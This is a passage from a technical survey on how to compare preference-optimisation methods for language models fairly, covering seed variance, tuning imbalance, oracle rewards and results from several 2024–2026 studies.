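Even an error-free evaluation would not settle which of two methods is better, because each score belongs to one trained model, and training the same method again produces a model with a different true quality. The random seed sets the order of the training data, the starting values of any new weights and, in methods that sample responses during training, those responses. Experimenters add more variation when they try several values of the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$) and choose which checkpoint to report.

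### Luck in the best of several runs

Write the measured score of one trial as $\mu + T + E$. Here $\mu$ is the method's average quality, $T$ is how far this particular trained model departs from the average, and $E$ is evaluation noise. If $T$ and $E$ are independent and normal, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$, the best of $k$ trials has an expected score of

$$\mu + c_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

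where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. It is 0 for one trial, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. The arithmetic is the same as for best-of-N sampling, with trained models in place of responses.

Suppose a new method and DPO are equally good, with $\tau = 1$ point and $\sigma = 1.8$ points. A researcher tries the new method 20 times and DPO five times, and reports the best score of each. On average, the new method's best score is 3.8 points above its mean and DPO's is 2.4 above, so the new method appears 1.4 points better. The new method scores higher 80% of the time, because each of the 25 scores is equally likely to be the highest and 20 of them belong to the new method. If DPO gets only one trial, the new method's expected lead is 3.8 points and it scores higher 95% of the time.

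Of the winner's 3.8-point lead over the method's average, only $c_k\tau^2/\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, or 0.9 points, reflects a better model. The other 2.9 points are noise that happened to favour it. Scoring the winner on fresh prompts removes this noise on average. If the trials had different hyperparameters, later runs with the winning settings should keep the 0.9-point gain. If they differed only in their seeds, the gain is specific to that one trained model, and retraining loses it. Confirming that a method is better therefore takes new training runs as well as new prompts.

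Choosing among checkpoints has a weaker form of the same effect, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and so count as fewer independent trials. Extra tuning can also find settings that really are better, which gives the more heavily tuned method a second advantage.

### Eight methods under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days to tune eight direct methods under a common two-stage protocol. They first trained the model on example conversations from the UltraChat dataset (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on fixed preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine these stages and have no $\beta$. The researchers separated the stages and added a $\beta$ that scales the methods' scores.

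Adding a separate SFT stage and tuning $\beta$ both had large effects. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.8% when trained in one stage and 24.1% after a separate SFT stage, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Tuning $\beta$ later added 3.5 points to ORPO and 8.3 to ASFT. On a summarisation task with Llama 3.2 3B, it added 43 points to ASFT. Researchers who tested ASFT only at its default setting would have attributed its low score to the method rather than to the lack of tuning.

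For most methods, the main sweep combined at least six values of $\beta$ with up to four learning rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. With the best settings, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of the summarisation comparisons, and ASFT won 87%. The 3B models trained on UltraFeedback also had scores similar to one another. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO scored 21.5% on Arena-Hard and DPO 19.0%, each with a 95% interval of about two points either way. No method clearly beat DPO there, and several did worse.

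The methods that did worse, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are all pointwise, which means they push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so their losses depend on the difference between the two scores. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. The two groups separated in the same way on both benchmarks with Mistral 7B. If the grouping were irrelevant, a complete separation in the predicted direction would have a probability of 1 in 70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four.

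A stricter test kept the score the same and changed only the ranking type. With the score from a method called AlphaPO, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model averaged 31.6% on six mathematics benchmarks after pairwise training and 29.2% after pointwise training. At 7 billion parameters the difference was only 0.2 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of a model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which does not improve the ranking. On very easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard ones it cannot learn the difficult pairs with either type of training, so the difference should appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

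The methods received different amounts of tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, NCA had 36 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, DPO had 18 and SimPO had seven. This imbalance cannot explain the pairwise methods' lead, because the pointwise methods had at least as many trials as any pairwise one. Averaged over its three best settings, each pairwise method also had a higher length-controlled win rate than every pointwise method, so the lead did not depend on one lucky setting. But the imbalance and the lack of repeated training runs make small differences, such as the one between SimPO and DPO, harder to interpret. The paper's standard deviations appear to measure variation across repeated evaluations, since even the untrained base model has one.

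### Settings that do not carry over

Researchers often save money by tuning a method on one model or dataset and reusing the settings elsewhere. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested whether this works for DPO. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$, and scored the trained models on eleven benchmarks.

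At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 DPO settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84% of comparisons with the worst. The best setting improved on the SFT model by only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below where it started. A careless choice of settings for the DPO baseline could therefore create a larger gap than DPO's whole benefit. Seed variation is unlikely to explain the range, even though each setting had only one run. If the settings were equally good, a range this wide would require a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points between runs, and a run one standard deviation above average would win 62% of comparisons with an average run.

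On the chat benchmarks, nine shared settings ranked similarly at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.70, and fairly similarly across the three larger models. Every correlation between one of the two smaller models and one of the larger three was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings chosen on a small model could be among the worst for a larger one. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best shared settings for the original preference data were the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback, judged on all the benchmarks together.

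Validation loss was a poor guide to the best setting. At the smallest model size, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat scores. Partial runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. A researcher can therefore discard bad settings early and use the saved compute to tune each model and method separately.

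### Twenty versions of DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used the computing budget for repeated runs instead of tuning. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and Li measured accuracy on 1,319 new problems.

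Testing 19 alternatives against DPO requires a correction for multiple comparisons. If none of them differed from DPO and the tests were independent, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0026. ORPO had the highest mean accuracy, 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but its $p$-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold. No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

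Several of the alternatives could be a few points better than DPO, even though none was significantly better in this experiment. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. An alternative that varied as much would need a true lead of about 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected significance threshold.

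Li also ran each method at default settings, which for SimPO were $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. To meet that target, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by $\gamma/\beta$, which here is 5 nats, or a factor of about 150 in probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a $\gamma/\beta$ ratio of 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, following Meng and colleagues' recommendation, and found 0.8 best for mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. SimPO's poor result may therefore reflect the settings more than the method.

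### A ranking that reverses with model size

In a second experiment, Li compared methods at several model sizes. The SFT model learned from the correct solutions supplied with the problems. KTO uses responses labelled good or bad individually instead of in pairs. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K under two rules for recognising an answer. The strict rule accepts only the required format, and the flexible rule also accepts others.

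| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the strict rule, SimPO rises from last place to first as the model grows, while SFT falls from first to last. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but used the same learning rate and $\beta$ at every size. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO settings change between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the reversal could instead arise because the fixed settings suit different methods at different sizes.

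The 7B column also amounts to one run per method. Li trained some of the 7B models with two seeds, but a bug made the runs identical. The training code never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so every run used the examples in the same order. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. After Li fixed the bug and retrained, three runs averaged 49.1%, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The ranking of the five methods at that size did not change. Li also repeated some of the 3B runs, but with only one or two seeds per method, and did not repeat the 7B runs. The bug may also have affected the 20-method experiment. Twelve of the 20 methods ended with the same loss on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy reported for each.

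Li also trained the two sizes differently, updating all the weights of the 1.5B models but using LoRA at 7B. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained 3B models both ways and found little difference. The results were 18.4% and 18.0% for SFT, and 6.9% both times for SimPO.

That check is weak because accuracy at 3B mostly measured formatting. Before training, the 3B model answered 62.9% of the problems correctly under the flexible matching rule but only 10.7% under the strict one. In Li's original run, SFT raised strict accuracy to 18.0% and lowered flexible accuracy to 44.3%, a gain of about 7 points under one rule and a loss of about 19 under the other. An exact-match checker doesn't give higher scores for long or confident answers, but it can still reward a method for something other than correct reasoning.

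Formatting also accounts for SimPO's first place at 7B. Under the flexible rule, SimPO drops to fourth and DPO leads. The flexible rule must have misread some correctly formatted answers, because it scored SimPO lower than the strict rule did. But Gorbatovski and colleagues also found DPO ahead of SimPO on GSM8K, by 83.0% to 78.9%, using tuned settings and a different starting model of the same size. SFT still falls from first place to last under the flexible rule, so the ranking does seem to depend on the set-up, though not in the simple way that the strict scores suggest.

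### How much seeds matter

Published estimates of seed variation differ by a factor of several hundred. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a study of which response pairs are worth labelling, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how large a difference to trust. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the same data five times, changing only the seed. The average score on four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Five runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, due to small irregularities in parallel computation, so changing the seed added no detectable variation.

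IPO and SimPO were much less stable on AlpacaEval 2, where each had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across five seeds. Sampling error on 805 prompts would contribute at most about 1.7 points, so most of the variation came from training. Changing only the seed would typically shift either method's score by several points.

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference of 0.8 points in the average benchmark score as significant. When they repeated both the selection of response pairs and the training, the standard deviation was 0.6 points. Two single runs of the same method would then differ by at least 0.8 points about a third of the time.

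*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger variation in online DPO. The study compared random selection of response pairs with an active strategy that picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain and pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. Each condition had three seeds. Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate and took 20 times as long per cycle.

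In one condition, a weak reward model labelled responses from Llama 3.2 3B for harmlessness. Random selection had a mean win rate of 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, which would be consistent with two runs near 96% and one near 29%. Active selection averaged 96.5% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Depending on the seed, a single-run study could have found either a tie or a very large advantage for active selection.

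Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile settings, but their results do not establish this. On UltraFeedback prompts with the same model and reward model, the active strategy was the unstable one, averaging 43.9% with a standard deviation of 34.1 points, while random selection averaged 80.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Three seeds are too few to compare rates of collapse, because a method that collapses in one run out of six will show no collapse in three runs 58% of the time.

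| Study | Training and measure | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | IPO or SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Li | DPO at 1.5B, GSM8K, after the bug fix | 3 | 0.6 |
| Li | DPO at 1.5B, GSM8K, 20-method experiment | 5 | 2.3 |
| Oh and colleagues | Online DPO, random pairs, GPT-5 as judge | 3 | 0.1 |
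| Oh and colleagues | Online DPO, random pairs, weak reward model | 3 | 38.7 |

Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise estimates. With three normally distributed runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it, so Li's two figures for DPO may describe the same variation. How far training changes the model probably matters too. In Melikidze and colleagues' stability tests, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by about 3 points, while IPO and SimPO raised it by 27 to 30, which left more room for runs to diverge.

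In online training, the policy's responses become its next training data, so an early difference between two runs can grow. With a weak reward model, some runs learn to exploit its errors and collapse while others do not. A standard deviation describes such results badly, and reporting every run is more informative.

These differences determine how many runs a comparison needs. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, three runs of each give about an 80% chance of detecting a two-point lead at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 3.6 points, achieving the same chance takes about 50 runs of each.

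### Measuring a null result first

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, recommend measuring how much improvement an experiment shows when nothing has improved. They studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers to mathematics problems, but the idea applies to any comparison of trained models. They evaluated an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as the trained ones.

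The untrained model answered the same 200 problems twice, always choosing the most probable next token. It appeared to learn six problems and forget nine, mostly because of how the server grouped requests into batches. In a separate test, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two passes when the server handled many requests at once, and four changed when it handled them one at a time.

A single comparison of an untrained model with itself can miss false gains, so it needs repeating. Xu and colleagues examined a statistic that counts how many previously unsolved problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On a second evaluation, the untrained model solved seven of 25 such problems without any training. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven and seemed to fix the statistic, but across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter version still counted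 5.8% of the unsolved problems as gains. These comparisons required no extra evaluations, because every training run began by evaluating the same untrained model.

Repeated evaluations of the starting model measure evaluation noise but cannot predict how much results will vary between training runs. Self-training on majority-vote answers, for example, changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds. For preference optimisation, a fuller null test would compare DPO with itself, treating it as two methods, each with its own seeds, hyperparameter search and choice of checkpoint. Repeating this test would show how large a lead the whole procedure produces between identical methods, and a new method's lead would have to exceed it.

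## Comparing methods with the reward that produced the labels

Repeated runs and equal tuning reduce the effect of luck on a comparison, but they do not remove the errors of a learned reward model or a judge. Experimenters can remove both kinds of error by using an oracle reward, the function that produced the preference labels, if they can also compute it for any new response. The gold model of Gao and colleagues was an oracle reward, but they trained their policies only on learned proxies. Training a policy directly on the oracle's scores makes it possible to compare it with policies trained on proxies.

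### Four versions of one comparison

Suppose an oracle labels a set of response pairs. DPO trains on the pairs. PPO trains either on a reward model fitted to the same pairs or on the oracle's scores for its own new responses. Either an ordinary judge or the oracle then compares each policy's responses with the reference policy's. In an invented example, the win rates are as follows:

| PPO's training signal | Judge's evaluation | Oracle's evaluation |
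|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | PPO 65%, DPO 63% | PPO 58%, DPO 62% |
| Oracle reward | PPO 68%, DPO 63% | PPO 70%, DPO 62% |

DPO's win rates are the same in both rows because its training does not change.

Most published comparisons belong in the top left cell, where PPO leads by two points. When the oracle scores the same responses, DPO leads by four. The policies are identical in the two cells, so the six-point swing comes from the evaluation. In this example, the learned reward model overrates long responses, PPO has learned to write them, and the judge also favours them. In the bottom row, PPO has not learned to write long responses, and the judge slightly underrates its output. An experimenter therefore can't measure the judge's bias for one pair of policies and subtract it from the results for another.

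Down the right-hand column, the scorer stays fixed and only PPO's reward changes. PPO gains 12 points, which is how much it lost to the reward model's errors. In the judge's column, the same change appears to add only three points, because the judge shares some of those errors.

The bottom-right cell measures how well each method optimises a known goal. The top-right cell matters more to a developer who has only a set of labelled pairs, at least if the people who labelled them resemble the oracle. DPO can be the better choice for that developer even though PPO is the better optimiser. The choice of prompts, the random seeds and unequal tuning can still distort the results in all four cells.

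### Equal information

The main objection to the bottom row is that PPO gets more information than DPO. PPO can query the oracle about every response it writes, while DPO learns from fixed pairs. A PPO run that scores 512 responses per step collects 512,000 numerical scores in 1,000 steps, each for a response from the policy at that step. A dataset of 100,000 pairs gives DPO 100,000 preference labels, on responses that its current policy may no longer produce. PPO's eight-point lead in the example could come from the extra information rather than the algorithm.

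One way to make the comparison fairer is to use online DPO, with the oracle labelling each new pair of responses. Both methods then learn from feedback on their own responses, although PPO still receives a score for each response, while DPO receives only the oracle's preference between two.

Another reply is to compare the methods using the same number of oracle queries. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* does this to compare ways of choosing which responses to label. Its best strategy picks two responses that each have some chance of being the best one, according to an ensemble of reward models. This strategy needed about a tenth as many queries to match the win rate that ordinary sampling reached with 30,000. One method can therefore get much more information than another from the same number of queries.

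How much the objection matters depends on how hard labels are to obtain. People cannot score half a million responses during a training run, so a result that depends on such access is little evidence of how well a method learns from human preferences. When a program computes the reward, extra queries are easy to make, and a method should get credit for using them well.

### When the true reward was not enough

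The original DPO paper includes an early experiment of this kind, in which the method with more information performed worse. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews and used it to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which were two to eight tokens long. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations. Each opening's four continuations formed six pairs, giving 150,000 pairs in all, and the more positive continuation in each pair was always labelled as preferred.

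The researchers trained DPO on these pairs. They trained one version of PPO on a reward model learned from the pairs, and another, PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), on the classifier's own scores. They ran PPO-GT both with a standard library's settings and with their own implementation, which normalised the rewards and used better-tuned settings. To vary the strength of the KL constraint, they used four target divergences for PPO and four values of $\beta$ for DPO. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy.

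DPO had the highest true reward at every KL divergence, higher even than PPO-GT, which trained directly on the true reward. Reward-model error can't explain this result, because PPO-GT had no learned reward model. Judge bias can't explain it either, because the classifier that produced the labels also scored the policies.

The remaining explanation is that PPO optimised poorly. At any given KL divergence, no policy can have a higher average reward than the exact solution $\pi^*$ with that divergence, since such a policy would also score higher on the objective that $\pi^*$ maximises. A perfect optimiser with access to the true reward would therefore achieve the same reward as $\pi^*$, and DPO could at best match it. Since DPO scored higher than PPO-GT at the same divergence, PPO-GT must have fallen short of the highest achievable reward.

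This argument applies to PPO as Rafailov and colleagues ran it, on one simple task with a small model, so it doesn't show that PPO has to fall short. Still, it shows that using the true reward protects a comparison from reward error but doesn't guarantee that either method is working properly.

### One reward, several versions of PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how much PPO's settings matter when the reward is not in doubt. They trained Code Llama, a programming model, on APPS, a collection of programming problems. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed all of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the researchers used the same tests to determine which were correct.

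Starting from a basic PPO with batches of 64 responses, they added three changes one at a time. Advantage normalisation puts the learning signals in each batch on a common scale. Larger batches make each update less noisy. A moving reference policy slowly follows the policy being trained, so that the KL penalty does not hold it close to its starting point. The table gives the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved with at least one of five programs:

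| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On the introductory problems, basic PPO scores 16 points below iterative DPO, while the final version of PPO scores 10 points above it. The tests that supplied the reward and scored the programs were equally reliable throughout, so the reversal is due entirely to PPO's implementation.

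The table is weaker evidence that PPO is better than DPO. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO component by component but kept DPO's learning rate at one value. PPO also made 16 passes through the problems, so it had at least 16 scored programs for each problem, while iterative DPO had five per round. When none of the five was correct, iterative DPO used a solution from the dataset as the winner, so some of its data did not come from its own policy. The results also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 30.0%.

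In a dialogue task with a learned reward, the three changes raised PPO's average score only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.718, as measured by a separate reward model. DPO scored 0.611. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. That 12-point lead has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. Human raters gave PPO a somewhat larger lead, 45 to 29.

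Xu and colleagues tested the effect of fresh labels on a safety dataset. DPO trained on the existing pairs produced safe responses 71.8% of the time. They then repeatedly sampled new responses from the latest DPO policy and labelled them with a learned reward model. After two rounds, DPO's safety rate was 99.7%, about the same as PPO's, but its responses were still much less helpful than PPO's.

Small batches are unlikely to explain why PPO-GT lost in the sentiment experiment. Rafailov and colleagues' own implementation used batches of 1,024, twice Xu and colleagues' default. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the sentiment task, so the cause of PPO-GT's shortfall remains unknown.

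### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, reports results for both rows of the oracle column for modern chat models. The researchers used Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, as the oracle. They first trained Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to imitate 100,000 responses from a larger model. For preference training, they took 120,000 other prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The supervised model wrote several responses to each prompt. The response with the highest oracle score became the winner, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the loser.

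The oracle also scored the results on three sets of prompts. The researchers used 1,024 LMSYS prompts to choose settings and checkpoints, another 1,024 for testing, and the AlpacaEval prompts to test on a different kind of request. They ran the best setting of each method three times at 8 billion parameters, but only once at 70 billion because of the cost.

To change one part of a method at a time, they wrote many methods as versions of a single loss. With $\hat r_\theta$ for the policy's implicit reward and $r^\star$ for an explicit reward, the loss for two responses is

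$$\mathbb{D}\big[\,\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2)\;\big\|\;\eta\,\big(r^\star(y_1)-r^\star(y_2)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance and $\eta$ sets the scale of the rewards. The policy learns how much better one response is, not just which is better. One choice of $\mathbb{D}$ converts both gaps into win probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them. DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite, so that the winner should always win. A squared distance, applied to new responses and measured relative to the average of the others, gives REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

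The table shows win rates against the supervised model, as judged by the oracle. "RPO" refers to the version with the KL distance and four responses per prompt.

| Method | Training signal | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Oracle, fixed pairs | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | Oracle, fixed pairs | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
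| KTO | Oracle, fixed responses | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| RPO | Oracle, fixed responses | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| RPO | Oracle, new responses | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| RLOO | Oracle, new responses | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| RPO | Learned, new responses | 57.3% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| RLOO | Learned, new responses | 57.3% | 56.7% | 52.6% | 53.8% |

At 8 billion parameters, as in the invented example, the ranking of RLOO and DPO reverses when RLOO's training reward changes. On the LMSYS prompts, RLOO beats DPO by 7 points when it trains on the oracle's scores, but trails by 13 when it trains on a reward model learned from the same preference data. The 95% intervals extend at most 1.2 points to either side, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. The reward model's errors lower RLOO's score by about 21 points, roughly the size of DPO's improvement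 over the supervised model.

The learned reward kept rising during training while the oracle's reward fell, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. The results for the learned reward are probably too favourable, because Sun and colleagues chose checkpoints by the oracle's score on the validation prompts, and a developer would not have that score. However, they trained the reward models with a simple recipe and did not look for a better one, so the 21-point loss applies to these particular reward models and not to learned rewards in general.

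At 70 billion parameters, DPO beat RLOO by 3 points on LMSYS and 6 on AlpacaEval, even when RLOO used the oracle reward. As in the sentiment experiment, reward error cannot explain the gap. Several of the RLOO runs crashed partway through training. RPO, which used the same oracle and also trained on new responses, did not crash and beat DPO by 4 points on LMSYS and 3 on AlpacaEval. These differences are uncertain because each method had a single run, but they suggest that RLOO did worse because of its optimisation.

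The two RPO rows that use the oracle have the same loss and source of scores, so comparing them isolates the effect of new responses, which added between 4 and 9 points. A larger number of oracle queries does not explain the gain at 70 billion parameters, because the online run scored at most 64,000 responses (250 steps of 64 prompts, with four responses per prompt), whereas the fixed dataset contained 480,000. Scoring the policy's current responses evidently provided more useful information.

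Repeated rounds of fixed-data training support this explanation. In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter policy wrote new responses, the oracle scored them, and RPO trained on the resulting dataset. On the LMSYS test prompts, the win rate rose from 75.9% to 85.2% and then 90.3%. Three rounds of online training gave 85.7%, 88.3% and 90.1%. Online training's first-round lead of nearly 10 points therefore disappeared by the third round. On AlpacaEval, online training stayed slightly ahead, at 93.8% against 92.2%.

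Changing other parts of the methods had smaller effects. When training on fixed data, using four responses per prompt instead of two made no clear difference. DPO and SimPO scored within a point or so of each other at 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, DPO led by 2 points on LMSYS and 5 on AlpacaEval, but each method was run only once, so the lead may not recur.

### Where MT-Bench could not separate two conditions

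Before comparing methods, Sun and colleagues tested their evaluation measures. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model three times on preference data built from LMSYS prompts and three times on data built from synthetic prompts. The oracle's average reward and win rate rose clearly during training, and the average reward on the validation prompts separated the two conditions (5.498 against 5.465, each with an interval of about ±0.006). MT-Bench scores, which came from another language model acting as judge, fluctuated too much to show either the improvement during training or the difference between conditions.

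They concluded that their set-up is a better test of training methods than MT-Bench. That is probably right, but the contrast does not show that the oracle is the only reason. If results vary equally from prompt to prompt in both tests, the standard error is 3.6 times as large on MT-Bench because it has 80 questions instead of 1,024 prompts. MT-Bench also measures something the models were not trained to improve, so a real improvement in the oracle's reward may not raise the MT-Bench score. Having the oracle score responses to only 80 prompts would have separated these explanations.

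The oracle's ranking of the two datasets also depended on the test prompts. Training on LMSYS prompts gave the higher win rate on the LMSYS test set, 70.5% against 67.3%. Training on synthetic prompts gave the higher average reward on AlpacaEval, 5.635 against 5.600, and the intervals did not overlap. Even when an oracle decides which response is better, researchers still have to decide which prompts matter.

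### The same pairs for both methods

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, avoided the equal-information objection by giving offline and online IPO the same labels. They trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on existing preference data and used it to relabel the pairs. Offline IPO trained on those pairs directly. Online IPO first trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label new responses from the current policy. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. This comparison corresponds to the top right cell of the invented example and has the added advantage that both methods used the same loss.

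The gold model scored each policy against a strong fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. The four tasks were two on helpful and harmless dialogue, one on summaries and one based on Chatbot Arena. In all four, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at equal KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The higher peak matters because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence can be a misleading measure of how far two methods have optimised. Tuning did not favour online training, since Tang and colleagues used one group of settings for it but pooled the results of a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths for offline training.

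They then tested five possible explanations. The first was that online training sees a wider range of responses. They saved every pair that an online run had produced and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. This policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena task, where it came close to the online result. Replaying the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, so the order of the data explained most of the difference on the other tasks, although slight shuffling did not hurt performance.

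The second explanation was that offline data contain poor responses. But training on much better pairs, written by the final online policy, gave win rates only slightly above the starting policy's. The third was that offline policies are less accurate at picking the better response. The proxy model was more accurate than the policies, but offline policies classified the stored pairs more accurately than online policies did and still wrote worse responses. Among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

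Changing the loss or the model size did not remove the gap between online and offline training either. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the winner of each pair, online training kept its lead on most tasks, but shuffled online data now did about as well as fresh data. The gap narrowed slowly as policies got larger. Offline training improved most when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy, so that the data resembled the policy's outputs at the start of training.

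Tang and colleagues' main result seems to conflict with that of Sun and colleagues, who found that online training on a learned reward did much worse than DPO. Reward-model size doesn't explain the difference, since Tang and colleagues' proxy was about a fourteenth of the size of their gold model, while Sun and colleagues' larger reward model was about a fifth of the size of theirs. Other differences could matter. Tang and colleagues evaluated on prompts from the training set, where a proxy should make fewer errors, and their proxy read both responses together before choosing between them. Neither study varied these factors, so it is still unclear when a learned reward is good enough for online training to be worthwhile.

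### A comparison without an oracle

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) were equally careful with the data but had no oracle. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, with both DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, and trained PPO's reward models on the same pairs that DPO used. They then averaged results over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

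PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (mean 0.7). If neither method were better, the same method would lead on all five about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive even though the differences are small. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness, so an average that gave truthfulness more weight could reverse the ranking.

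On the benchmarks that require longer answers, best-of-16 sampling gained 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. After PPO training, the larger reward model raised the overall average by only 0.6 points over the smaller one, mostly because of school mathematics. Ivison and colleagues concluded that better reward models are hard to turn into better policies.

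Without an oracle, the reason is hard to establish. The larger reward model may still have had errors that PPO exploited, or PPO may have failed to use a reward that was accurate enough. The benchmarks may also have measured something other than what the reward model was trained to score. A PPO run on the source of the labels would distinguish these possibilities, but for several of the datasets that source is a group of people. Ivison and colleagues' study is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know what benchmark results to expect from each method, and Sun and colleagues' study to a researcher who wants to know why the methods differ.

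### Scoring with probabilities instead of verdicts

An oracle can also make an evaluation more precise by supplying preference probabilities in place of random verdicts. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* samples the simulated rater's verdicts in training, but for evaluation it takes the probability $p$ that the rater prefers the policy's response and averages it over 2,048 prompts.

Both procedures estimate the same win rate $w$, because a random verdict equals $p$ on average. They differ in their variance. The variance of a single random verdict is $w(1-w)$, and it splits into two parts:

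$$w(1-w) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The first part is the randomness of the verdict once the two responses are fixed, and the second is the variation in $p$ across prompts and response pairs. Averaging probabilities removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged.

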